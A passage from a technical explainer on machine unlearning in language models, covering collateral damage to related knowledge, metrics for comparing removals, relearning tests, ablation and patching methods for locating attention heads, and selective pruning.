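An engineer can't judge the last of these by reading the texts. In the MUSE-Books benchmark, the forget and adjacent texts come from the same fictional universe and resemble each other more than those in any other benchmark tested. Yet in Zephyr-7B, the forget texts shared fewer of their most important weights with the adjacent texts than with ordinary English. Preserving the model's knowledge of the adjacent texts is therefore an easier test of a removal than their similarity suggests.

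### Why damage gathers next to the target

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, explain the pattern with a linear model, in which the prediction for an example is θ·x, the weights θ multiplied by the example's features x and added up. A simple way to remove an example x_f is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse so that the error on that example grows. Each step adds a multiple of the example's own features to the weights:

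θ′ = θ + c x_f

The prediction for any other example x_q therefore changes by

θ′·x_q − θ·x_q = c (x_f·x_q)

The last product is large if the two examples have similar features and zero if they have none in common. The extra squared error grows with the square of that product. For features of equal length, an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one has nine times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.3, because 0.9² is nine times 0.3².

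Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. After they made the network forget nines, accuracy fell most on the digits that it represented most like nines. Further training on the retain set only partly repairs the damage. In their analysis of another method, which gives the forgotten examples random labels, this training restores performance on the retained examples but not on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones.

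Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 500 small training photographs in each of 100 classes. They took a network trained on all the images and removed the influence of 250 of the 500 couch images. For comparison, they retrained a network from scratch without those 250. The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches | Removed couches |
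|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (the ideal) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 68.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 70.6% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 73.2% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 53.4% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points across all the retained images, but by 33.1 points on the retained couches. The 250 retained couches are about 0.5% of the retained images, so misclassifying another third of them lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Yet they account for roughly an eighth of the additional errors, about 25 times their share of the images.

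Removing the couches is an example of untraining. The ideal network still recognises 47.4% of the removed couches, because it learned about couches from the other 250. After gradient ascent, the network still recognised 68.6% of them, so the method removed too little of the target and also severely damaged closely related abilities.

Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the removed images, appears to do little harm overall but lost 25 points on the retained couches. Dolgova and Stich's own method, the local teacher, did much better. It trains a small network on the retained images most similar to the removed ones, then uses that network's predictions as new labels for the removed images. Damage to neighbours is therefore avoidable, at least for couches in a small image classifier.

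### Comparing methods fairly

The longer a removal runs, the more the model tends to lose of both the target and the protected functions. If two researchers stop at different points, the difference in their results partly reflects when they stopped. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by measuring each method at many strengths.

One of their measures is extraction strength, which estimates how much of an answer the model has memorised. Take a question and its correct answer, which is n tokens long. Give the model the question and the first k tokens of the answer, and find the smallest k from which it completes the rest exactly. Then

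ES = 1 − k/n

If a model needs to be given the first five tokens of a 20-token answer to complete it, the extraction strength is 0.75. It is 1 if the question alone is enough, and 0 if the model never completes the answer. The measure can detect knowledge in a model that no longer begins the answer by itself but still continues it correctly. Forget strength is 1 minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength is the average extraction strength on the retain set. Higher is better for both.

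To vary the strength of a removal, Lee and colleagues blend the original weights θ₀ with the weights θ after a strong removal:

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

They raise α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 models ranging from untouched to fully altered. They then plot retain strength against forget strength for these models and compute the area under the extraction strength curve (AUES). A larger area means that the model keeps more for the same amount of forgetting.

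MU95 measures how well a model has forgotten when its general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original value, so that methods are compared at the same point. Lee and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Its forgetting score compares the model with one that never trained on the forgotten authors. On their scale, zero is best and a Llama model scored −20.37 before any removal, so an MU95 of −10 is better than one of −15.

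An invented example shows why this matters. Two methods, A and B, have these retain strengths as forgetting increases:

| Method | Forget strength 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.868 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.932 |

Comparing methods at different forget strengths can make the worse one look gentler. Suppose A's inventors stop at a forget strength of 0.4 and B's inventors at 0.8, and they report losses in retain strength of 0.04 for A and 0.10 for B. A looks gentler only because it forgot half as much. At a forget strength of 0.4, B has lost just 0.02, and at 0.8, A has lost 0.22. B also does better if both methods stop when retain strength falls to 0.95, as in MU95, because its forget strength is then about 0.55, compared with about 0.42 for A.

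Both measures still depend on an average over the retain set. Gradient ascent on the couches would easily have passed a 95% threshold even though it lost a third of the retained couches. A careful engineer would draw one curve for the whole retain set and another for the adjacent set.

### Sorting removals with TRIAGE

TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou's method, looks inside the network as well as at test scores. For each weight in the attention and feed-forward layers, it measures how strongly a small change would affect the model's prediction error on a set of texts. Squaring these values and averaging them over the texts gives a long list F, which describes how sensitive the model is to each weight on that subject. If F′ is the same list after the removal, the shift is

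‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list as a vector. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate the shift for forget texts, adjacent texts and generic texts from Wikipedia, and then apply these rules in order:

1. **No effect:** all three shifts are below 1.5%.
2. **Globally destructive:** the generic shift is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two.
3. **Partly localised:** the adjacent shift is smaller than the forget shift.
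4. **Mostly collateral:** the adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift.

They chose the 0.75 threshold after seeing the data. In their WMDP results, no ratio fell between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that range would have sorted the methods the same way.

The next table gives results for seven of the 12 methods tested on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP. RMU and Adaptive-RMU disrupt the model's activations on forget texts, while NPO and DPO train the model to assign lower probability to its old answers. The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy the model lost.

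| Method | Class | Forget shift | Adjacent shift | Generic shift | Forget accuracy lost | Adjacent accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No effect | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| RMU | Partly localised | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | Mostly collateral | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | Mostly collateral | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
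| DPO | Mostly collateral | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| SPUL | Globally destructive | 5.24% | 5.54% | 21.87% | 55.1% | 59.0% |

Of the other five, RSV and Obliviate had no effect, SimNPO was mostly collateral, and gradient difference and LoKU+FILA were globally destructive.

RMU was the only method that counted as partly localised, and it barely qualified. The uncertainty ranges of its forget and adjacent shifts overlap. On the biology texts alone, the adjacent shift was slightly larger (6.03% against 5.98%), although the forget shift was larger in a separate check on biology. RMU also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary virology, biology and computer security by more than a quarter.

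The shifts don't measure damage directly. Among the methods that spared generic text, DPO shifted the adjacent texts most, but the model lost only 6.6% of its accuracy on the adjacent questions. Across all 12 methods, the gap between forget and adjacent shifts had almost no correlation with the same gap in accuracy (r = −0.13). Accuracy on the adjacent questions is therefore better evidence of collateral loss, and a large adjacent shift is a reason to ask more of those questions.

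A class also describes one run on one model, and is weak evidence about the method in general. RMU had no effect on Qwen3-32B, and its effect on Zephyr-7B was mostly collateral. On MUSE-Books, NPO shifted the forget texts by 13.29% and the adjacent texts by only 0.03%, a far cleaner result than on WMDP. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that this is because the model had learned the books in a short, separate round of training, while its hazardous knowledge came from all of its original training. If so, experiments on recently added knowledge make removal look easier than it will be for the knowledge developers most want to remove.

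### The relearning test

A model can fail every question in the forget set because the knowledge is gone, which is erasure, or because the knowledge no longer reaches the output, which is suppression. To tell the two apart, the relearning test briefly trains the model after the removal and measures how much of the knowledge comes back. Suppressed knowledge should return quickly, while erased knowledge should take about as long to learn as it would in a model that never had it.

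Early relearning tests trained the model on the forget set again and counted the steps until its accuracy recovered, as *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes. Some papers still use relearning speed as a score, including *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026). But a model will learn whatever answers it trains on, whether or not it knew them before. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) therefore requires training text that gives no direct information about the test questions. The relearning text in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) likewise consists of paragraphs about the removed topic that leave out the answers.

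Siddiqui and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration, using a small image classifier. They removed unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and many methods brought accuracy on those pictures down to about 50%, the same as in a network retrained without them, so by that measure the removal was perfect. They then trained the networks further on only the retain set, which contained none of the removed pictures. For many of the methods, accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at 50%. The retain set could not have taught the networks those pictures, because the retrained network would then have improved too.

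Without that comparison, the result would have been ambiguous. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model released before TOFU existed on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, though it had never seen anything about them. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model guess. In a relearning test on such data, accuracy could therefore rise even if the model retained none of the knowledge being tested.

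Other recoveries suggest that the removal failed. Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which RMU cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to guessing. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five harmless examples could hardly have taught the model hundreds of hazardous facts, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

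The best control is a model that never saw the target and receives the same extra training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) treats it as the ideal reference, and Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it into their scoring in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They examined 398 public models from which other researchers had removed TOFU authors with eight methods, and ran a relearning test on a selection of them. They trained each selected model on some of the forgotten authors, then asked it questions about others. An answer counted as revived if its score had been below half of the original and rose to at least half after this training. They subtracted the control's revival rate and called the remainder excess revival.

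In the same study, the same removal method could give very different results depending on its settings. With gradient difference, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, relearning revived 80% of answers under some settings and only 2.5% under others. For RMU the figures were 69.5% and zero. A separate measurement inside the networks had already shown that the removals with low revival rates went deeper, which supports the view that relearning detects a real difference.

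A model can also pass the relearning test because it is ruined. *Less is More* (2026) found no recovery after gradient ascent and attributes this to the model having already collapsed. Ataee and Triantafillou saw the same on WMDP after training on 50 forget documents. RMU models regained 27 percentage points of accuracy and Adaptive-RMU models 30, while models treated with gradient ascent, gradient difference or LoKU+FILA regained at most about one. Models on which unlearning had no effect also regained almost nothing, because they had lost nothing. Low recovery is evidence of successful removal only if the model had lost the target and kept its other abilities.

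Small recoveries are hard to interpret. In *BLUR* (2025), models recovered their answers more fully when the relearning text was closer to the removed subject, but even meaningless Lorem Ipsum text improved the answers slightly. This slight improvement is more likely a general repair of the model's output than a return of knowledge.

Capabilities in large models usually lack this control, because nobody has trained the same model without the relevant knowledge. We therefore can't tell from the WMDP results how much of the RMU model's 27-point gain was new learning from the 50 documents rather than recovered knowledge. The untouched models gained almost nothing from the same documents, but they already had the knowledge, so they are a poor substitute for a model that never had it. Each test also uses a fixed amount of training, and an attacker with more data may recover more.

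Engineers should also avoid using the final test during removal. Song and colleagues used an audit that searches a model's activations for the names of forgotten authors, and its score predicted how quickly a model would recover. When they trained models to lower that score, it improved from 0.67 to 0.55, but the models forgot less well, and the share of answers that revived rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

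## Perturbing components to draw the map

Once the tests are ready, the engineer disturbs components and records how the scores change. There are several ways to do this, and they can produce quite different maps of the same network.

| Method | What the engineer does | What an effect shows | Cost for N components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the component's output to zero | The network needs something in that output | N runs of the test |
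| Mean ablation | Puts in the component's average output over many texts | The network needs the part of the output that varies | N runs, plus one to compute the averages |
| Resample ablation | Puts in the output from another text, picked at random | The same | N runs, or several times N to average over draws |
| Activation patching | Puts in the output from a chosen, closely matched text | The component carries the difference between the two texts | N + 2 runs for each pair of texts |
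| Gradient estimate | Calculates roughly what patching would do | The component probably carries that difference | A few runs in total |
| Adding along a direction | Adds a chosen pattern to the residual stream | The pattern can cause or disturb the behaviour | One run for each direction and strength |

### What to put in a component's place

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero may be a very unusual value for the component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on a text x into two parts:

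h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is the difference between its output on text x and that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Suppose a head adds about 10 to one of the numbers in the residual stream on every text, varying between 9 and 11 with the content. Later layers were trained with this contribution always near 10. Setting it to zero may make those layers fail, and the head will then look vital even if the variation between 9 and 11 hardly matters.

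The choice of ablation method can matter a great deal when many connections are ablated at once. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the larger models' accuracy fell below 0.4% when 71 to 95% of the connections between components were set to zero. With mean ablation, the models still scored between 14 and 68%.

Mean and resample ablation mislead in a different way. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete only information that varies across the chosen texts. If all the texts are about biology, mean ablation leaves in place whatever a head does for biology in general, because that is part of the head's average output. The average may also be a value the component never outputs, such as zero for a component that outputs −10 on half the texts and +10 on the other half. Resample ablation avoids this by inserting only real outputs, but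 an output from the wrong text can push the network towards the wrong answer.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of harm spoofing, to distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information itself. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the component's output. No replacement that ignores the input can have lower expected damage, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage done by different constants, and that average cannot be lower than the damage done by the best constant.

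They tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Most of what zero ablation measured on this task was therefore spoofing. Zero ablation is still the right test if the engineer is going to delete a head outright, but replacing the head with a well-chosen constant would remove just as much information about the text and probably do less collateral damage.

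### Patching from a matched text

Activation patching gives the engineer more control over what the map shows. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the engineer saves its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the engineer replaces one component's output with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

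The choice of prompts determines which components the map includes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would find the components that track the language. Patching doesn't reveal components that do the same work for both prompts. An engineer who patches between prompts about two pathogens would therefore find what distinguishes them, and could miss the general knowledge that makes both dangerous.

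Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Patching from clean to corrupted tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Suppose component C works only if both A and B do. Breaking either A or B then stops C, so both appear on the map, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still broken. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, while breaking either has no effect. Ablating one component at a time would then miss both, just as removing one hippocampus from a patient with two healthy ones can fail to show what the hippocampus does. Real networks contain such backups, in which later heads can partly make up for one that has been switched off.

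Some researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise instead of swapping a word. Zhang and Nanda found that this can distort the map. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping words. In GPT-2 small, noise made one head appear to hurt performance on a task it helps with, probably because the noise put the network into states that had not occurred in training.

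The choice of score also affects which components appear important. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to the model's raw score for an answer might raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is an even cruder measure, because when several components each contribute a little, only the one that tips the answer from wrong to right may appear to matter.

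### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every neuron in a large model would take hundreds of thousands of runs. A gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes, gives an estimate for all of them at once. If a is a component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ its activation on the corrupted one, and L the score, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

This estimate is accurate only if the score changes at a constant rate between a and a′. Suppose the score equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and that a is 3 and a′ is 0. Patching would lower the score from 1 to 0. But the score is flat at a = 3, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, and the map would show no effect for a component that decides the answer.

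A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.4, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true value of −1.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared this averaged version with relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network. The two methods' scores for the same components correlated only weakly (0.36). Their maps for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the averaged version's maps for two different tasks shared 56%. The choice of method therefore affected the map more than the choice of task did. Gradient estimates are useful for picking candidates, but the engineer should actually ablate those candidates before removing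 anything.

### Adding activity, as an electrode does

Ablation resembles what the electrode does to speech, which it interrupts. But the electrode works by adding activity, and on the motor strip it produces a movement. The closest match in a network is to add a pattern to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is a direction in activation space and α is the strength, which corresponds to the current in Penfield's stimulation. To find a direction for a subject, an engineer can take the model's average activations on texts about it and subtract the average on other texts. The engineer then increases α and watches whether the model starts mentioning the subject or fails at a task it could do before.

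Each test takes little compute, but there are infinitely many directions, so the engineer cannot work through them all as a surgeon works across the cortex. A large α also pushes the residual stream into states the network never reaches on its own. Surgeons have the same problem with strong currents, so they watch for after-discharges, but there is no generally accepted equivalent warning sign for networks.

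Even a modest push can change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that patching a set of directions can activate a dormant pathway. Suppose one number in the stream varies with the subject of the text but no later layer uses it, while another is always zero but would affect later layers if it changed. A direction that combines the two will vary with the subject, and pushing along it will change the output, even though the network never used that direction to handle the subject. Adding activity can show that a pattern is able to produce a behaviour, but as with the voice that Baldwin's patient heard under the electrode, only removal shows whether the behaviour depends on it.

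### How large a piece to test

An engineer can test a single neuron, a single attention head, or a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons. Smaller pieces take more work to map, and Li and Subramani show that the size of the piece also changes what the map is useful for.

They studied six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components. A task's map consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples. They drew one set of maps from heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and another from individual feed-forward neurons. Then they set everything on a task's map to zero and measured the damage to that task and to the other five.

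| | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Components to choose from | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of an example's components that are on the task's map (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own map rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Maps made of large components were stable but couldn't be used to spare other capabilities, since removing the addition map lowered performance on a science test about as much as removing the science test's own map. All six maps for Llama 3.2 3B shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole feed-forward blocks. Removing neurons caused far more specific damage, but each example relied mostly on neurons that were not on the map. Mean ablation gave similar results, so the choice of zero ablation doesn't explain them. Li and Subramani also tried features from a sparse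 autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts, in one model, but these didn't combine the stability of large components with the specificity of neurons.

Attention heads lie between these extremes. They are small enough that removing a few may spare most of the network, and few enough to test directly.

### Finding a few heads among a thousand

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that are necessary for one capability and unimportant for others. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The obvious method is greedy search, which switches off each head in turn, keeps off the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats. Finding five heads this way takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations, each requiring a full run of the test.

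Their method switches off random subsets of heads and works out afterwards which heads were responsible. It fits the equation

y = Φx + ε

where y lists the change in accuracy in each run. Φ is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each run and a column for each head, and a one means that the head was off. The unknown x lists the effect of switching off each head, and ε is whatever the sum fails to explain.

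With 100 runs and 1,024 unknowns, ordinary algebra cannot find x, because infinitely many answers fit. Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task. The second is additivity, meaning that the effect of switching off several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Bair and colleagues then use a method called Lasso, which finds the x that minimises

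(1/2M) × ‖y − Φx‖² + λ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_N|)

M is the number of runs and N the number of heads. The first term penalises a poor fit, and the second penalises the total size of the effects, so heads get an effect of zero unless the data require otherwise. (In practice, they estimate the baseline accuracy in the same step.)

A toy network with eight heads shows how this works. It scores 80% when intact. Head 3 is worth 30 points, head 6 is worth 12, and the rest are worth nothing, but the engineer doesn't know this. Each head is off in exactly two of five runs:

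| Run | Heads switched off | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 50% | −30 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 50% | −30 |
| 3 | 2, 6, 8 | 68% | −12 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 7 | 68% | −12 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 80% | 0 |

Run 5 suggests that heads 1, 4, 5 and 8 do nothing, so head 3 must account for the loss in run 1. Head 3 also accounts for the whole loss in run 2, which rules out heads 2 and 7, so head 6 must account for the results of runs 3 and 4. This took five runs, whereas testing each head separately would have taken eight.

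Other answers fit the same numbers. In one, head 6 does nothing, heads 2 and 4 contribute 12 points each, and switching off head 5 improves accuracy by 12. But the absolute values of the effects in that answer add up to 66 points, compared with 42 in the first, so Lasso selects the first.

Now suppose that heads 2 and 7 back each other up, so that removing either one alone is harmless but removing both lowers accuracy by 20 points. Only run 2 has both off, and its accuracy falls to 30%. Lasso now assigns 10 points each to heads 2 and 7 and reduces head 6 from 12 points to 2. All three estimates are wrong, but they fit every run perfectly, so the engineer can't tell from the fit that additivity has failed.

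The saving grows with the size of the network, because the number of runs needed rises roughly with k log(N/k), where k of the N heads matter. For Llama 3.1 8B and mathematics, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs with about 20 heads off in each, so each head was off about twice, as in the toy case. The next table compares the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. General accuracy is the average over four tests of common sense, reading, science and general knowledge.

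| Search method | Evaluations | GSM8K accuracy lost (points) | General accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 1.3 |
| Each head once, then the top five | 1,024 | 47.9 | 2.4 |
| Subsets chosen purely at random | 200 | 39.5 | 1.9 |
| Subsets balanced so that each head is off equally often | 100 | 48.4 | 1.1 |

Across all the tasks in this comparison, the method needed 100 to 400 evaluations. The figure of 48.4 was fairly lucky, since the average over three random seeds was 40.6. The count of 100 also understates the evaluations needed, because it leaves out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs at three different subset sizes, which comes to 1,800 evaluations if each combination starts afresh. That is still about a third of the evaluations greedy search needs, but more than testing every head once.

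### What happened when they removed five heads

Bair and colleagues set the top five heads to zero in six models. They tested coding with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

| Model | GSM8K lost (points) | Share of original GSM8K score | General lost | MBPP lost (points) | General lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 69% | 1.0 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 62% | 1.3 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
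| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 52% | 1.0 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 | 50% | 0.7 | 49.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 73% | 1.0 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 | 51% | 0.2 | 36.0 | 2.2 |

These effects are large given that only half a percent of the heads were removed, or about one percent in the smallest models. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by only 6.0 points, so the map was clearly informative. Mean ablation of the mapped heads lowered the score by 36.3 points, nearly as much as zero ablation, so spoofing by an unusual value cannot explain most of the loss. The heads also matter beyond the test that identified them, since removing the GSM8K heads lowered the score on a separate test of plain arithmetic by 60.2 points.

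Removing only two attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B, L16H21 and L15H13 (layer 16, head 21 and layer 15, head 13, counting from zero), lowered its GSM8K score by about 35 points. Earlier work had found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. For swearing, all four search methods ranked the same head first, and removing it alone cut the number of swear words by 82%. However, that test used only 12 prompts, and results in other models varied widely between seeds.

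The mathematics results from Bair and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that larger models localise capabilities more strongly. The two larger Llama models lost more points than the smallest one, but they started from higher scores, and the loss as a share of the original score shrinks as the Llama models grow. The Qwen models show no trend on mathematics.

### Heads that almost everything needs

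In five of the six models, the search also turned up heads whose removal damages many tasks at once. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads. These are the three in Llama 3.1 8B, with the accuracy lost from switching off each one alone, rounded to whole points:

| Head | General | Coding | Mathematics | Swearing and rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H31 | 13 | 47 | 6 | 7 |
| L1H29 | 38 | 63 | 81 | 0 |
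| L1H31 | 26 | 41 | 81 | 8 |

Without L1H29, the model scores almost zero in mathematics and coding. On GSM8K, it often repeats a single sentence of its reasoning, and on MBPP, it answers every exercise with the same prime-checking function. L0H31 attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani found a head with a similar attention pattern among the 17 components that all their tasks shared in Llama 3.2 3B.

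Universal heads are the nearest thing in these networks to eloquent areas, and Bair and colleagues excluded them from removal, much as a surgeon would. The precaution matters because such heads can look like excellent targets to an engineer who checks only the forget set. Switching off L1H29, for example, reduces accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions from 72.5% to 25.1%, which is no better than guessing.

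The match with eloquent areas is loose, though. A speech area is eloquent because one important function depends on it, even if the patient can see and walk without it. The filter catches heads that many tasks depend on, so it would miss a head that only coding depends on. That head could end up on the list for mathematics unless someone also tested coding.

### How far to trust the map

Bair and colleagues state that the heads are necessary but not sufficient. When they kept the task's heads and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly. This fits the earlier finding about L16H21 and L15H13. If those heads fetch the numbers in a sum, removing them stops the model from calculating, but the calculation itself may happen elsewhere and survive. Bair and colleagues aimed to locate capabilities, not unlearn them, and they report no relearning test, so we cannot tell from their results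 whether the ability was erased or only made inaccessible.

The map also depends partly on the search. If we treat the top five heads from testing each head once as the correct answer, the new method found an average of 1.7 of them in 100 runs and 2.7 in 300. Bair and colleagues say this is because only two heads are important and the rest of each list is mostly noise. That is plausible for mathematics, where every method found both heads. An engineer should therefore confirm each head separately before removing it, because removing a head that was listed by chance may cause collateral loss without helping to remove the target capability.

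Sparsity is not guaranteed for other networks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model for images and text, *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found that the damage levelled off only after 26 to 30 heads per task were removed.

The evidence on additivity is mixed. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) fitted similar sums to image classifiers, and the sums predicted the effects of new ablations well. But they used 50,000 to 200,000 runs, or 2 to 22 per component, whereas Bair and colleagues used one run for every ten heads. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), a method that also models interactions between heads was better than plain Lasso at choosing which heads of Llama 3.1 8B to keep, and interactions increased in deeper layers. Bair and colleagues matched ProxySPEX at finding heads whose removal damages mathematical performance, but they gave ProxySPEX only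 a tenth of its usual number of runs. Adding up separate effects is probably good enough to find a few dominant heads, but less reliable for predicting the effects of a larger removal.

The method worked worst on hazardous knowledge, the target that matters most for safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the five heads it found for each WMDP subject lowered scores by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. Greedy search did not produce large losses either, so the weak results are not due only to the shortcut. For biology, the heads from the balanced subsets included none of those that greedy search found.

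In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, removal seemed to work far better. Switching off one head, L0H14, reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.5% to 23.4% and lowered the GSM8K score by only 1.3 points. But it also reduced accuracy on MMLU's broad exam questions from 60.4% to 23.7%. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head serves knowledge questions in multiple-choice form. Yet removing it did not harm performance on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The usual testing software scores ARC by the probability the model gives each full answer, while MMLU and WMDP require a letter, so the head may just help the model pick a letter. In that case the hazardous knowledge would be intact, and anyone could get it by asking an open-ended question.

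**Nearby abilities.** Like the overall score in the couch experiment, the general score can hide serious damage. Removing the coding heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowered the average by 3.7 points, but accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag fell by 9.1 points. An average can even stay level while one ability improves and another declines. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found small sets of heads whose removal improves performance on one task, and proved for a simplified model that the same removal can harm another.

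None of the four tests is as close to mathematics as ordinary virology is to dangerous virology. Coding would be a better check, and Bair and colleagues had the tests for it, but their full tables leave blank how removing the heads for mathematics, coding, swearing or rhyming affects the other three capabilities. The lists of heads are mildly reassuring. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads for GSM8K and MBPP do not overlap, and among the four capabilities only swearing and rhyming share a head, L14H12.

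Separate lists of heads don't guarantee separate effects, however, because one head may supply information that another needs. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) compared locating objects in pictures with judging how they are arranged. Each ability was most sensitive to the loss of its own heads, so the separation was real, though not necessarily complete. For language models, testing each of four capabilities after removing the heads for each of the other three would take 12 more evaluations per model, far fewer than it took to find the heads.

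## Ways of removing what the map has located

Bair and colleagues removed heads by making the ablation permanent, which is the simplest method. Most unlearning methods alter weights instead of deleting whole components. Some use a map of the target, some also map the functions that should be spared, and several of the best known use no map.

### Deleting neurons

Selective pruning maps both the target and the functions to spare. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, recorded how active each neuron was on the forget set and on the retain set, usually as the average size of its activation, ignoring the sign. They then scored each neuron:

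score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

The small constant ε avoids division by zero. Suppose the target is coding, the retain set is ordinary text, and ε is 0.01:

| Neuron | Average activation on code | Average activation on ordinary text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 18.2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 1.9 |

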